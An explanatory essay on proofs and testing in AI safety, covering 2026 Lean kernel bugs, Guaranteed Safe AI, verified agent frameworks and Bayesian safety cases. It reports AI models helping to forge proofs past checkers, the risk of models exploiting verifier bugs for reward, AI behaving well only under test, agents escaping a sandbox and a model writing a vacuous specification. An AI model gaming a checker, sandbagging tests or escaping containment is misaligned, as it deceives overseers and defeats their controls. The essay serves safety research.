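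On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by three and add one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently.

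The disproof was invalid. On 28 July Gopinathan traced it to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report and released it the same day.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation at length. When the kernel processed certain nested data types, it built a simplified version and checked that instead. The simplified version left out any parameter that the type did not use, so the kernel never checked those parameters. The false proof had an invalid expression hidden in one of them.

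Nanoda did check the parameters, but a different bug kept it from detecting the problem with that expression. Its developer had fixed this bug about a week before Gopinathan's report, and only the older version accepted the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

There is no sign that the bug affected any established result. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because an earlier stage of Lean checks the parameters and rejects the invalid expression. An attacker had to write a program that bypassed that stage and sent the data type straight to the kernel. The danger is greatest for people who accept proofs from strangers or AI systems, or import other people's code.

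More direct evidence comes from rechecking Mathlib, the Lean community's main library of mathematics, which many other proofs build on. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that kiota, a kernel written from scratch, accepts all of Mathlib after about 37 minutes. Kiota also rejects a test proof based on the Collatz exploit, so Mathlib's theorems do not depend on that bug.

In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) showed how serious the flaw was by using it to prove that 0 = 1. Lean listed no special assumptions for this proof, even with the strictest checking. Brossard advised organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their proofs on the corrected kernel. Rechecking takes less work than rewriting the proofs because a computer can do it unattended.

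### More bugs in August and September

Lean's release notes for August 2026 list five confirmed bugs, including the Collatz bug, that could let Lean accept a false proof. Two of the five could also defeat comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking untrusted proofs, unless the user also ran an external checker.

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a mock proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The theorem is true, but the proof exploited a flaw in a function that extracts part of a text. When one byte is requested at an enormous position, the function should return an empty text. Its logical definition does, but the compiled version returned the whole text. By combining the two results, a user could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one.

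The proof used a shortcut called native_decide, which accepts the result of running compiled code and so adds the compiler to the trusted base. The kernel was not at fault this time, and proofs that don't use the shortcut were unaffected. Users can see whether a theorem relies on the compiler by having Lean list the theorem's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the memory problem behind the bug within about three hours and the mismatch between definition and compiled code within five days.

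Lean's release notes for September 2026 describe three further ways to prove a contradiction, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found with the company's internal models. One exploited a flaw in Lean's runtime, which counts a program's references to each object in memory to determine when to free the space. The counter had only 32 bits and could wrap around after about four billion references. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could use this to corrupt the kernel's memory and make it accept a false proof.

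A bug in the Lean runtime can sometimes become a kernel bug, because the official kernel runs on that runtime. During the lean-zip argument, some programmers treated runtime bugs as much less serious than kernel bugs. That was reasonable for the bug they were arguing about, which nobody had used to forge a proof.

| Bug | What failed | What exposes the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Collatz disproof | The kernel skipped unused parameters | Current version of nanoda |
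| OpenAI, first bug | The kernel's answer to a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | Nanoda |
| OpenAI, second bug | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it could not classify an expression | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda at the time |
| OpenAI, third bug | A counter in the runtime overflowed | Checkers that don't use the Lean runtime |
| Trail of Bits | Compiled code disagreed with its definition | List of assumptions |

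According to Lean, all three OpenAI bugs need deliberately constructed input. Like the Collatz bug, they matter to people checking untrusted proofs rather than to people checking their own ordinary work.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found such bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, which checked the seL4 proof. This doesn't mean that the seL4 proof is wrong, but it is another reason to value the red team's attacks on the finished system.

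### What independent checkers add

An honest mistake in a proof is very unlikely to get past two separately written checkers, because it would have to coincide with a bug in each. An attacker, however, can search for a proof that exploits bugs in both. The Collatz disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, and the second of the OpenAI bugs could be exploited in both the official kernel and nanoda. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the two checkers' failure rates as if attacks on them were independent.

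Checkers that share code give less protection. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean, had the Collatz bug because its developers had copied the official kernel's method for handling those data types. Running the same kernel twice can be useless. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes how the official kernel rechecked a false proof based on the first OpenAI bug, made the same error, and accepted the proof again. Checkers that computed the faulty part independently rejected it.

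Lean's website now runs many checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs, so developers can see where the checkers disagree. In Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which uses the Collatz exploit, 15 of 19 programs reject the false proof, one crashes, and one declines to answer. The two that accept it are an old version of the official kernel and a program that reads the file without checking it.

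AI models helped find the Collatz exploit, the Trail of Bits bug and all three OpenAI bugs. Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026 credit GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to find another kernel bug that month. Brossard quotes Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, as saying, "This is going to keep happening." More bug reports should make the checkers stronger if users install the corrected versions.

The same ability is a problem when developers train an AI model by rewarding it for proofs that a checker accepts. A model that exploits a bug in the checker earns the same reward as one that finds a real proof, and *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* warns that such training could produce models skilled at deceiving people too. Running several up-to-date checkers during training would make bugs harder to exploit, but it would not help if the model proved the wrong theorem, since every checker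 would correctly accept the proof.

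## The proposal to give advanced AI quantitative guarantees

Every proof discussed so far concerns a system with a narrow job, such as adding noise to a count or keeping two programs apart on a drone. Some researchers want guarantees for AI systems with much broader jobs, such as running a power grid or designing medicines, and call their proposal Guaranteed Safe AI. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose AI system that meets it, so red teams have nothing to attack, and the dispute is about whether anyone could write the necessary specifications and environment models.

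### What would count as guaranteed safe

Dalrymple and colleagues require a quantitative guarantee produced using a specification, an environment model (their "world model") and a verifier. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The environment model should cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and make cautious assumptions where it can't be exact.

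Suppose an AI plans how much electricity each power station should produce. The specification might cap the chance of a blackout at one in a thousand per year. The environment model would describe how demand, weather and breakdowns vary, and the verifier would use it to check that each plan met the cap before the grid operator used it. Nobody would need to understand how the AI works internally, because the proof would be about its plans.

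Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on its own scale. The table gives a selection of the levels.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to agree with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges' intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for a limited property | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
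| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc testing | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a proved bound on the probability of failure |

The top level for environment models, level 5, is to use no model, because the specification then holds in every possible world. Level 10 for verifiers also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves. The robot arm's speed limit reaches that level because its proof takes one paragraph, but its specification is only at level 3. A high grade for the verifier is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the specification rules out.

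Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee, but their formal definition also includes asymptotic guarantees, in which an estimate approaches the truth as computing time increases. These belong at levels 6 and 7, and without a known rate of convergence they do not bound the failure rate when the developer stops the computation.

### Why testing might not be enough

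Testing can't establish very low failure rates in a reasonable time, and Dalrymple and colleagues give further reasons to doubt it for advanced AI. Someone could plant a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that a secret input sets off, and make it cryptographically hard to find without knowing that input. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A million trials without a failure would then provide almost no evidence about ordinary use, because the rule of three assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use. Finally, widespread use of powerful AI would change the world, so old tests would gradually stop representing current conditions.

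Proponents of the proposal draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proofs, because bridge engineers also rely on tested materials, generous margins and regular inspections.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods that still includes testing. Methods that take fewer resources, including red-teaming, would provide protection while researchers work on stronger ones.

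### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Sceptics object that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour on which to base a proof. They point out that no drone or self-driving car in service comes with a proof that it will not crash. The earlier cases support this point. The seL4 kernel has flown on a helicopter, but its proof covers the isolation of programs, not the flight. Mobileye's proof covers motion on the road, but it holds only if other drivers brake no harder than an assumed limit.

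Supporters reply that they want a bound on the probability of failure, and that this bound can be above zero. As with the robot arm's sensor, it can allow for a small chance, ε, at each step that the environment model is wrong. The sceptics' objection is then about how large ε is.

An AI agent that takes a million steps needs an ε of about one in 100 million to keep the risk from modelling errors below 1%. By the rule of three, establishing that from observation alone takes about 300 million steps without an error, in conditions like those the agent will meet. The guarantee would therefore depend on a statistical estimate with the same weakness that Dalrymple and colleagues find in tests of the AI. One practical advantage is that developers can keep using evidence about the environment after they replace the AI.

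A cautious model of human behavior needs less evidence. It can cover everything a person might do, with the AI required to be safe in each case, so nobody has to predict what the person will do. Mobileye's assumed limit on how hard other drivers brake works this way and has the same drawback. If the model allows for almost any behavior, the AI can do very little that is safe in every case.

Dalrymple and colleagues make two further replies. The first, a strong one, is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a written model at least lets regulators and the public challenge them. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must be able to predict the world accurately, so an accurate enough model must be possible. That doesn't follow so easily, because an attacker has to predict the outcome of only one plan that works, while a safety proof has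 to cover every possible plan. Even if the AI did contain a good enough model, people might be unable to read or audit it.

### Specifications beyond present science

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a more specific complaint about an earlier proposal by two of Dalrymple's co-authors, which would require DNA synthesis machines to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds describes this as asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Hatfield-Dodds is sympathetic to the field and maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs. Dalrymple and colleagues thank Hatfield-Dodds for contributing to their paper.

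Supporters can answer that a useful specification may be much simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If "certain" means those on a list, the machine only has to compare each order with the list, and engineers could use present methods to prove that it does so correctly. The proof would not cover a new pathogen, or one that a customer ordered in harmless-looking pieces, unless the specification included these cases.

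But the same paper gives a far more ambitious example, in which an AI verifies that the risk of any given sequence being used harmfully stays below a set bound. Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies fully to that version. Engineers can already prove that a system meets a modest specification, but nobody knows how to write the broader one that would prevent more harm.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are far too many for verification tools to handle. There has been some progress on size, since even the largest LipNeXt image classifiers come with certificates. But those certificates cover only small changes to a picture, which can be defined by a formula, and no comparable formula describes harmful advice.

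The supporters' better answer is to check what the AI produces rather than its weights. This works for a power plan or a computer program, which a verifier can examine before anyone uses it. It works poorly for conversation because, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, whether a chatbot's advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world. They consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying that would take a reliable way to read an AI's beliefs.

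Even where checking works, people still have to choose the checked system. Hatfield-Dodds expects them to keep using general-purpose AI wherever it performs better. Confining AI to answering questions wouldn't help for long either, because anyone can write a short program that asks the AI what to do next and carries out the answer.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the largest test of these ideas discussed here, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple directed when it began in 2024. The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

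The programme has since moved away from that aim. In November 2025 it cancelled its machine-learning strand. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), the team had come to expect that commercial progress would soon provide many of the AI capabilities it had planned to pay for. ARIA also dropped the second phase of work on physical applications. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that AI progress had been faster than projected and had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk models openly. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get the same abilities from an openly released model.

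Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 proposal, has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let many AI agents write proofs together, and on using those tools for cybersecurity. It runs until the end of 2027.

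Software is a much easier target because it already has a precise description, so a proof about it needs less modelling of the environment. AI is also getting better at writing the proofs. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from ARIA, cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications. Language models wrote a program and proved that it met its specification for 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

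ARIA also plans to have an independent red team attack the results. In each eight-week cycle, teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component. The red team, which can watch the whole process, then has a week to break the component. The final week is for studying the findings and choosing the next target. The call gives three reasons for attacking proved software: the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real attack route, and the trusted base may contain assumptions that fail in use. The HACMS red team found examples of the first two.

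ARIA planned to start the first cycle in September 2026. By December its web page listed eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million, but no finished demonstration. The project closest to the original aim was on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team had interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the industry's processes. This is useful preparation, but it isn't the deployed physical system with a proof that the sceptics asked for.

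### Verifying the software around a model

A narrower proposal is to prove guarantees about the framework through which an AI agent acts, which avoids modelling the AI or most of the world. The framework is an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests, such as opening a file or calling another program. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that the framework blocks forbidden requests, whatever the model outputs.

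They demonstrated this on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four kinds of action. The policy has three rules. The agent may read files only inside its own workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take no more than a set number of steps. The proof works as follows:

1. Treat the AI as a box that can return any action of the permitted types at any time. The proof makes no assumption about its training, intelligence or goals.
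2. Write an abstract model of a framework that obeys the policy, and prove that no sequence of actions makes it break a rule.
3. Write a detailed model of how the real framework works, and prove that each of its steps matches a step of the abstract model. By induction, every run of the detailed model then obeys the policy too.

If the AI asks for a file outside its workspace, the framework doesn't carry out the request. A more intelligent AI can't change this by asking more cleverly, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve, which is the proposal's main attraction.

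The proof depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified framework. If a bug in Python, the operating system, the sandbox or the processor opens another route, the proof doesn't cover it. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let users gain extra privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox. A formally verified kernel such as seL4 could strengthen the layer below, though its proof also assumes that the hardware works.

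The theorem covers only the detailed model, not the Python program that Dafny's compiler generates from it, and nobody has proved the compiler correct. Moon and Varshney therefore tested the Python program with both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted ones.

The policy also doesn't prevent harm by permitted means. An agent with an approved email tool can send a convincing lie, because the framework doesn't judge whether text is true. If the list of approved actions includes a general command line, the agent can run almost anything, and the guarantee means very little. Designers therefore have to keep the list short, which also limits what the agent can do.

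The experiment showed one risk of letting AI write the specifications. Moon and Varshney used Claude models to write the specifications and proofs, and normally hid the framework's code from the model while it chose the safety property, so that it couldn't just describe what the code already did. For comparison, they also ran the process with the code visible. In one workflow, the standard template for the property didn't fit the program, and the model that could see the code left the relevant field empty. A rule such as "every recorded file is inside the workspace" is always true if the program never records a file, so the theorem was correct but guaranteed nothing for that property. Dafny still accepted the proof, and it also passed three automatic checks meant to catch poor specifications.

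### Where a proof would have moved the risk

The assumption of effect exclusivity can fail in a real sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a sandbox that the company had tested and validated, and broke into another company's servers. A sandbox can block only what passes through it, so a proof that it contains an agent has to cover every possible way out. The tests had relied on a model of the sandbox that understated what one component could do. Kang and Kim argue that a proof about that model would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

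They conclude that a safety proof moves the risk to four places:

- **The verifier.** It must accept only valid proofs, which Lean's has not always done.
- **The mathematical theory.** It must be consistent, meaning that it can't prove both a statement and its opposite.
- **The definitions.** They must express what people mean by safety.
- **The fit between the model and the deployed system.** The real system must not be able to do anything that the model can't.

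If a consistent theory proves that a sandbox is never escaped, then no escape is possible in the model. If one were possible, someone could write it down as a finite list of steps. The theory can check any finite computation, so it would also prove that the escape happens, and would contradict itself. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, such a theory can't prove its own consistency, so some trust is always needed. But mathematicians have studied the same few theories for about a century, whereas each new sandbox is untried.

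Kang and Kim regard this as a good exchange, because many proofs can share everything on the list except the fit with the deployed system. But definitions seem harder to share than they suggest. Mathematicians can share a definition of a prime number, but the HACMS engineers had to write a new specification for each vehicle's behaviour, and some of those turned out to be wrong. Their practical advice is sound, though. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system that contains an agent so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and looking for a proof afterwards.

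### What laboratories publish instead

AI companies currently support their safety claims with tests, monitoring and expert judgement. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Anthropic acknowledges in the report, which covers the period to 15 July, that the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating, so the choice between the two ratings was partly a judgement.

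Outside reviewers can disagree with such judgements. In the February report, Anthropic also argued that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that argument with access to some unpublished material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support the rating.

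That rating covered only models up to Opus 4.6, so Anthropic needs new evidence for each substantially stronger model. Moon and Varshney's proof would still hold for a stronger model, but only for actions that pass through the framework. A more capable model is more likely to find a way around the framework, and their proof doesn't cover that possibility.

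## How to weigh a proof and test results in one safety case

Developers who rely on a proof like Moon and Varshney's also have to test whether an agent can get around the framework. Before they release the agent, they have to combine the proof and the test results into one argument, called a safety case. They can use probability theory to work out how much each adds to that argument.

### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

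Each of the smaller claims in a safety case needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise one AI safety case because its writers attached evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Without an argument, a reader can't tell whether, say, fifty failed attacks are enough to support the claim.

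The writers should also list reasons why each claim might be false, which safety engineers call defeaters. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, developers record each doubt and what they did about it. Some doubts always remain, and someone has to accept them as residual risk. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score, such as "seven out of nine doubts resolved". The score isn't a probability, because the two remaining doubts could be the most serious.

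The safety case for the robot arm with a speed limit of 0.25 m/s might include these claims, with invented evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| If the sensor, motor and brakes behave as assumed, the arm never exceeds 0.25 m/s | Proof, accepted by two checkers | The installed code may differ from the proved design |
| The sensor is never off by more than 0.01 m/s | Calibration records and tests with dirt and heat | Nobody has tested a sensor after a year of wear |
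| An arm moving at 0.25 m/s can't injure anyone | Measurements of impact force | The arm could trap a hand against a table |
| Nobody can tamper with the controller | Report of a failed two-week attack | The attackers had no access to the maintenance laptop |

The proof supports only the first claim. A red-team report can be listed as either evidence or a doubt. A failed attack is evidence for a claim if the argument includes reasons to believe the attackers were good enough, and a successful attack is a doubt about whichever claim it contradicts.

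All four claims have to be true, so small doubts about each one add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of an AI safety case. If the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the whole fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each part.

The same arithmetic shows where more work would help. Suppose the engineers are 99% sure of the robot arm's proof and 95% sure of each of the other three claims, which makes them 85% sure of all four. Making the proof certain would add less than one percentage point, while raising one of the other claims to 99% would add almost four.

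### A possibly perfect component

In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) describe a debate between a "statistical" camp, which wants to estimate failure rates from realistic tests, and a "perfectionist" camp, which wants evidence that the software has no faults.

Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, credits Bev Littlewood with an idea that connects the two, which is to treat software as "possibly perfect". Perfect software never has a dangerous failure, however long people use it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish this from correctness, because software can be correct according to written requirements that are themselves wrong. A proof makes software perfect only if the proof is valid, its assumptions hold in use, and its specification rules out every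 dangerous failure. If all this is true, the proof "applies", and the chance of failure is zero. Therefore

chance of failure per use ≤ (chance that the proof doesn't apply) × (failure rate if it doesn't),

where both numbers on the right can be upper limits. Engineers who know nothing about the failure rate can set it to 1. The chance of failure is then no greater than the chance that the proof doesn't apply.

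Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a proof applies, and expect the software to fail once in 1,000 uses if it doesn't. Before any testing, the chance that the next use fails is 10% × 0.1%, or 1 in 10,000. They then run 5,000 independent trials that represent real use, and none fails. Perfect software would always pass, but software that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass with a probability of only 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.67%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the proof doesn't apply is now

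(0.1 × 0.0067) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0067) ≈ 0.00075.

Confidence in the proof has risen to about 99.9%, and the chance that the next use fails has dropped to 0.00075 × 0.001, or 0.75 in a million. From the trials alone, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,700, by the rule of three.

Now suppose that one more trial violates the specification while every assumption holds. Perfect software can't do this, so confidence that the proof applies drops to zero, however high it was before. The estimated chance of failure rises more than a thousandfold, to 1 in 1,000. That figure was itself an assumption, and the engineers now have to rely on the data. One failure in 5,001 trials gives a 95% confidence interval that extends up to about 1 in 900.

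If a red team finds the counterexample, confidence in the proof also drops to zero. But the attack doesn't show how often the failure would occur in ordinary use, and the 5,000 clean trials still put an upper limit on that rate.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider it an advantage that a single failure can undo so much confidence. If a product with a reputation for having no design faults fails, people normally withdraw it until they have fixed the fault, or shown that the design wasn't to blame or that the risk is acceptably low.

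### Replacing a guess with the worst case

The failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was a guess, and other guesses give quite different answers. The table keeps the 90% initial confidence and the 5,000 clean trials.

| Failure rate if the proof doesn't apply | Expected failures per million uses, before testing | Confidence in the proof after testing | Expected failures per million uses, after testing |
|---|---|---|---|
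| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 0.75 |
| 1 in 4,800 | 21 | 96.2% | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 93.7% | 6.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 90.4% | 0.96 |

Assuming a lower failure rate for flawed software can raise the expected number of failures. Software that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 61% chance of passing all 5,000 trials, so passing them is only weak evidence that the proof applies. The expected number of failures is then eight times higher than for software that fails once in 1,000 uses. It drops again at much lower rates, because even flawed software would hardly ever fail.

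Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the guess by using whichever failure rate gives the worst prediction, here about 1 in 4,800. Engineers who are 90% confident in the proof can therefore claim at most 8 failures per million uses, whatever the failure rate would be if the proof didn't apply. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that a mixture of possible failure rates can't make the prediction worse. Using the worst case makes the claim about ten times weaker than the one based on 1 in 1,000.

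A guess about how often flawed software fails can look cautious and still be dangerously optimistic. For example, an engineer might think it pessimistic to assume that flawed software fails once in 100 uses. But software that bad would almost certainly fail within 5,000 trials, so under this assumption, 5,000 trials without a failure would remove nearly all doubt. Strigini and Povyakalo find the same problem with treating all failure rates as equally likely, which many people would consider neutral.

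The worst case also depends on what the engineers are estimating. If it is the chance that the next use fails, the worst case is a failure rate of 1 in 4,800, which leaves 96.2% confidence in the proof. But when they are deciding how confident to be in the proof itself, the worst case is a fault so rare that 5,000 trials provide no evidence about it. Their confidence then stays at 90%, so they can't quote 96.2% as a cautious figure.

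Even modest confidence in a proof helps with long-term predictions. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, with no prior belief, a year without failure gives only even odds of another. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that for someone who starts with 50% confidence that the system is perfect, the probability of a second year without failure is above 80%, even in the worst case. Starting with 90% confidence raises this to more than 95%. The probability of operating without failure falls over a very long future, but never below the initial confidence.

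The method has several variants. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) started from an expert's limited belief about a system's failure probability. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied conservative inference to self-driving cars, so that evidence gathered before road testing could reduce the mileage needed. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) dropped the assumption that trials are independent and included doubts about independence in the calculation.

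None of these methods can supply the initial 90%. It can come from the record of earlier proofs. If a team's last n proofs all turned out to apply, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too, which is 90% after eight successes. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that the team knows the old proofs applied. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, so for most systems the 90% is an expert's judgement.

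### Why more testing can't replace the proof

Rushby thinks random testing that matches real use can feasibly measure failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini reject any fixed limit, because what testing can measure depends on the system and the budget. But testing for some requirements would far exceed any plausible budget. In 2011 they noted that the protection system for a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands.

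Butler and Finelli's estimate of a 114,000-year wait for a first failure assumes that nobody improves the software during the test. Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. They took data from a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in ten hours, and the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

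Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command-and-control system, where almost twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures by less than a factor of four. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. Experiments have shown that the versions don't fail independently, because an input that is difficult for one team is often difficult for the others. Three versions that each fail once in 1,000 uses are therefore likely to fail together more often than once in a billion uses, which would be the rate if their failures were independent.

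A simple backup with a proof avoids this problem. Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor. If the main system fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in a million.

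Multiplying is valid here because whether the backup is perfect does not depend on which demand arrives. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect backup fails every time the main system does, so the result already allows for difficult demands. They warn that an assessor's doubts about the two systems may still be linked, for example if both were built to the same wrong requirement. If an attacker can make the main system fail at will, safety depends only on the backup, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect.

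### What failed attacks add

Engineers can't simply add red-team attempts to the 5,000 trials. Ordinary users might never produce a file like the one that crashed lean-zip's archive reader, so millions of ordinary trials could miss the fault, but an attacker who knows about it can cause a crash every time. For a system under attack, engineers should therefore assume a failure rate close to 1 if the proof doesn't apply, and they can't use ordinary trials without failures to raise their confidence much above the initial 90%.

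One way to weigh a failed attack is to plant flaws in copies of the system and count how many the red team finds. If the team finds 60% of the planted flaws but none in the real system, Bayes' rule raises 90% confidence in the proof to about 96%. This assumes a real flaw would be as easy to find as the planted ones. A flaw that escaped a proof is probably harder to find, and later attackers may have better tools, so the true figure is likely lower.

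The calculation also fails if the proof and the tests rely on the same wrong assumption. Suppose the proof of a car's braking system and the simulator used to test it both assume more grip than real roads provide, and the engineers' 10% doubt about the proof includes a 2% chance of such a shared error. The 5,000 clean simulated trials nearly eliminate the other 8 percentage points of doubt but can't reduce these 2. If the error would make the car fail once in 1,000 uses on real roads, the expected failures are about 22 per million uses instead of 0.75. The engineers would change this estimate by measuring the grip of real roads, but not by running a million more simulated trials.

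Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so testing was increasingly limited by how far engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that checks each answer.

### Aiming red teams at a proof's assumptions

According to Rushby, testers trying to break into a secure system aim for the assumptions behind its proofs, because these are the most attractive points of attack. Developers can help by giving the red team the proof, the specification and a list of everything in the trusted base, and asking for at least one attack on each item. For the robot arm, the testers could put dirt on the sensor, load the arm beyond its rating or delay the clock. They should also look for ways to hurt someone at a permitted speed, which would expose a gap in the specification.

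Evaluators can also save time by starting the attackers at the boundary the proof covers, as DARPA did when it gave the HACMS red team control of the Linux partition. Otherwise the team may spend all its time on outer defences and never test the proved part.

Rushby's biggest concern about a proof is that the formal specification doesn't mean what its writers intended, followed by gaps such as the one between the verified design and the running code. Errors in the verifier are a much smaller concern. If engineers can accept a 1 in 10,000 chance that a proof doesn't apply, Rushby would allow about a tenth of that for verifier errors and divide the rest between the other two. This ranking fits most of the failures in privacy software, vehicles and drones, but it assumes that nobody is trying to get a false proof past the verifier. For proofs from strangers, or from an AI model that is rewarded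 when the verifier accepts its work, the Lean bugs of 2026 are a good reason to attack the verifier much harder.

Engineers can find many specification errors before a red team starts. Rushby recommends trying to prove statements that ought to follow from the specification and looking for counterexamples to statements that ought to be false. In Moon and Varshney's experiment, for example, one property was true only because no run recorded a file. Trying to prove that at least one run records a file would have exposed the problem.

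### What to do when a test contradicts a proof

When a stress test produces a failure in a system with a proof, developers can work through these steps:

1. Reproduce the failure on the real system, with the same software version and settings. If the system makes random choices, repeat a fixed attack many times and compare the resulting confidence interval with the guarantee.
2. Compare the recorded run with the specification and with each assumption in the environment model. Until this is finished, restrict any use that could cause the same failure.
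3. Correct the claim in the safety case straight away, even if the repair will take months, because other people may be relying on it.
4. Repair the system or the proof, narrow the operating conditions, or add a monitor that detects when an assumption fails.
5. Retest the system, and record both the failure and the repair in the safety case.

The result of the second step determines which repair makes sense.

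| Result of the comparison | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The failure did not violate the specification | The archive reader in lean-zip crashed | Say clearly what the proof omits, then fix the unproved part or extend the proof |
| The system violated the specification after an assumption failed | A car braked harder than Mobileye's assumed limit | Allow for harder braking, narrow the operating conditions or add a monitor |
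| The system violated the specification although the environment model was right | Backpropagation Clipping leaked too much | Withdraw the guarantee and look for errors in the code, proof, verifier and measurement |

A monitor is a good choice only if its alarm leaves enough time to reach safety. A car that is already braking on ice may not have enough time.

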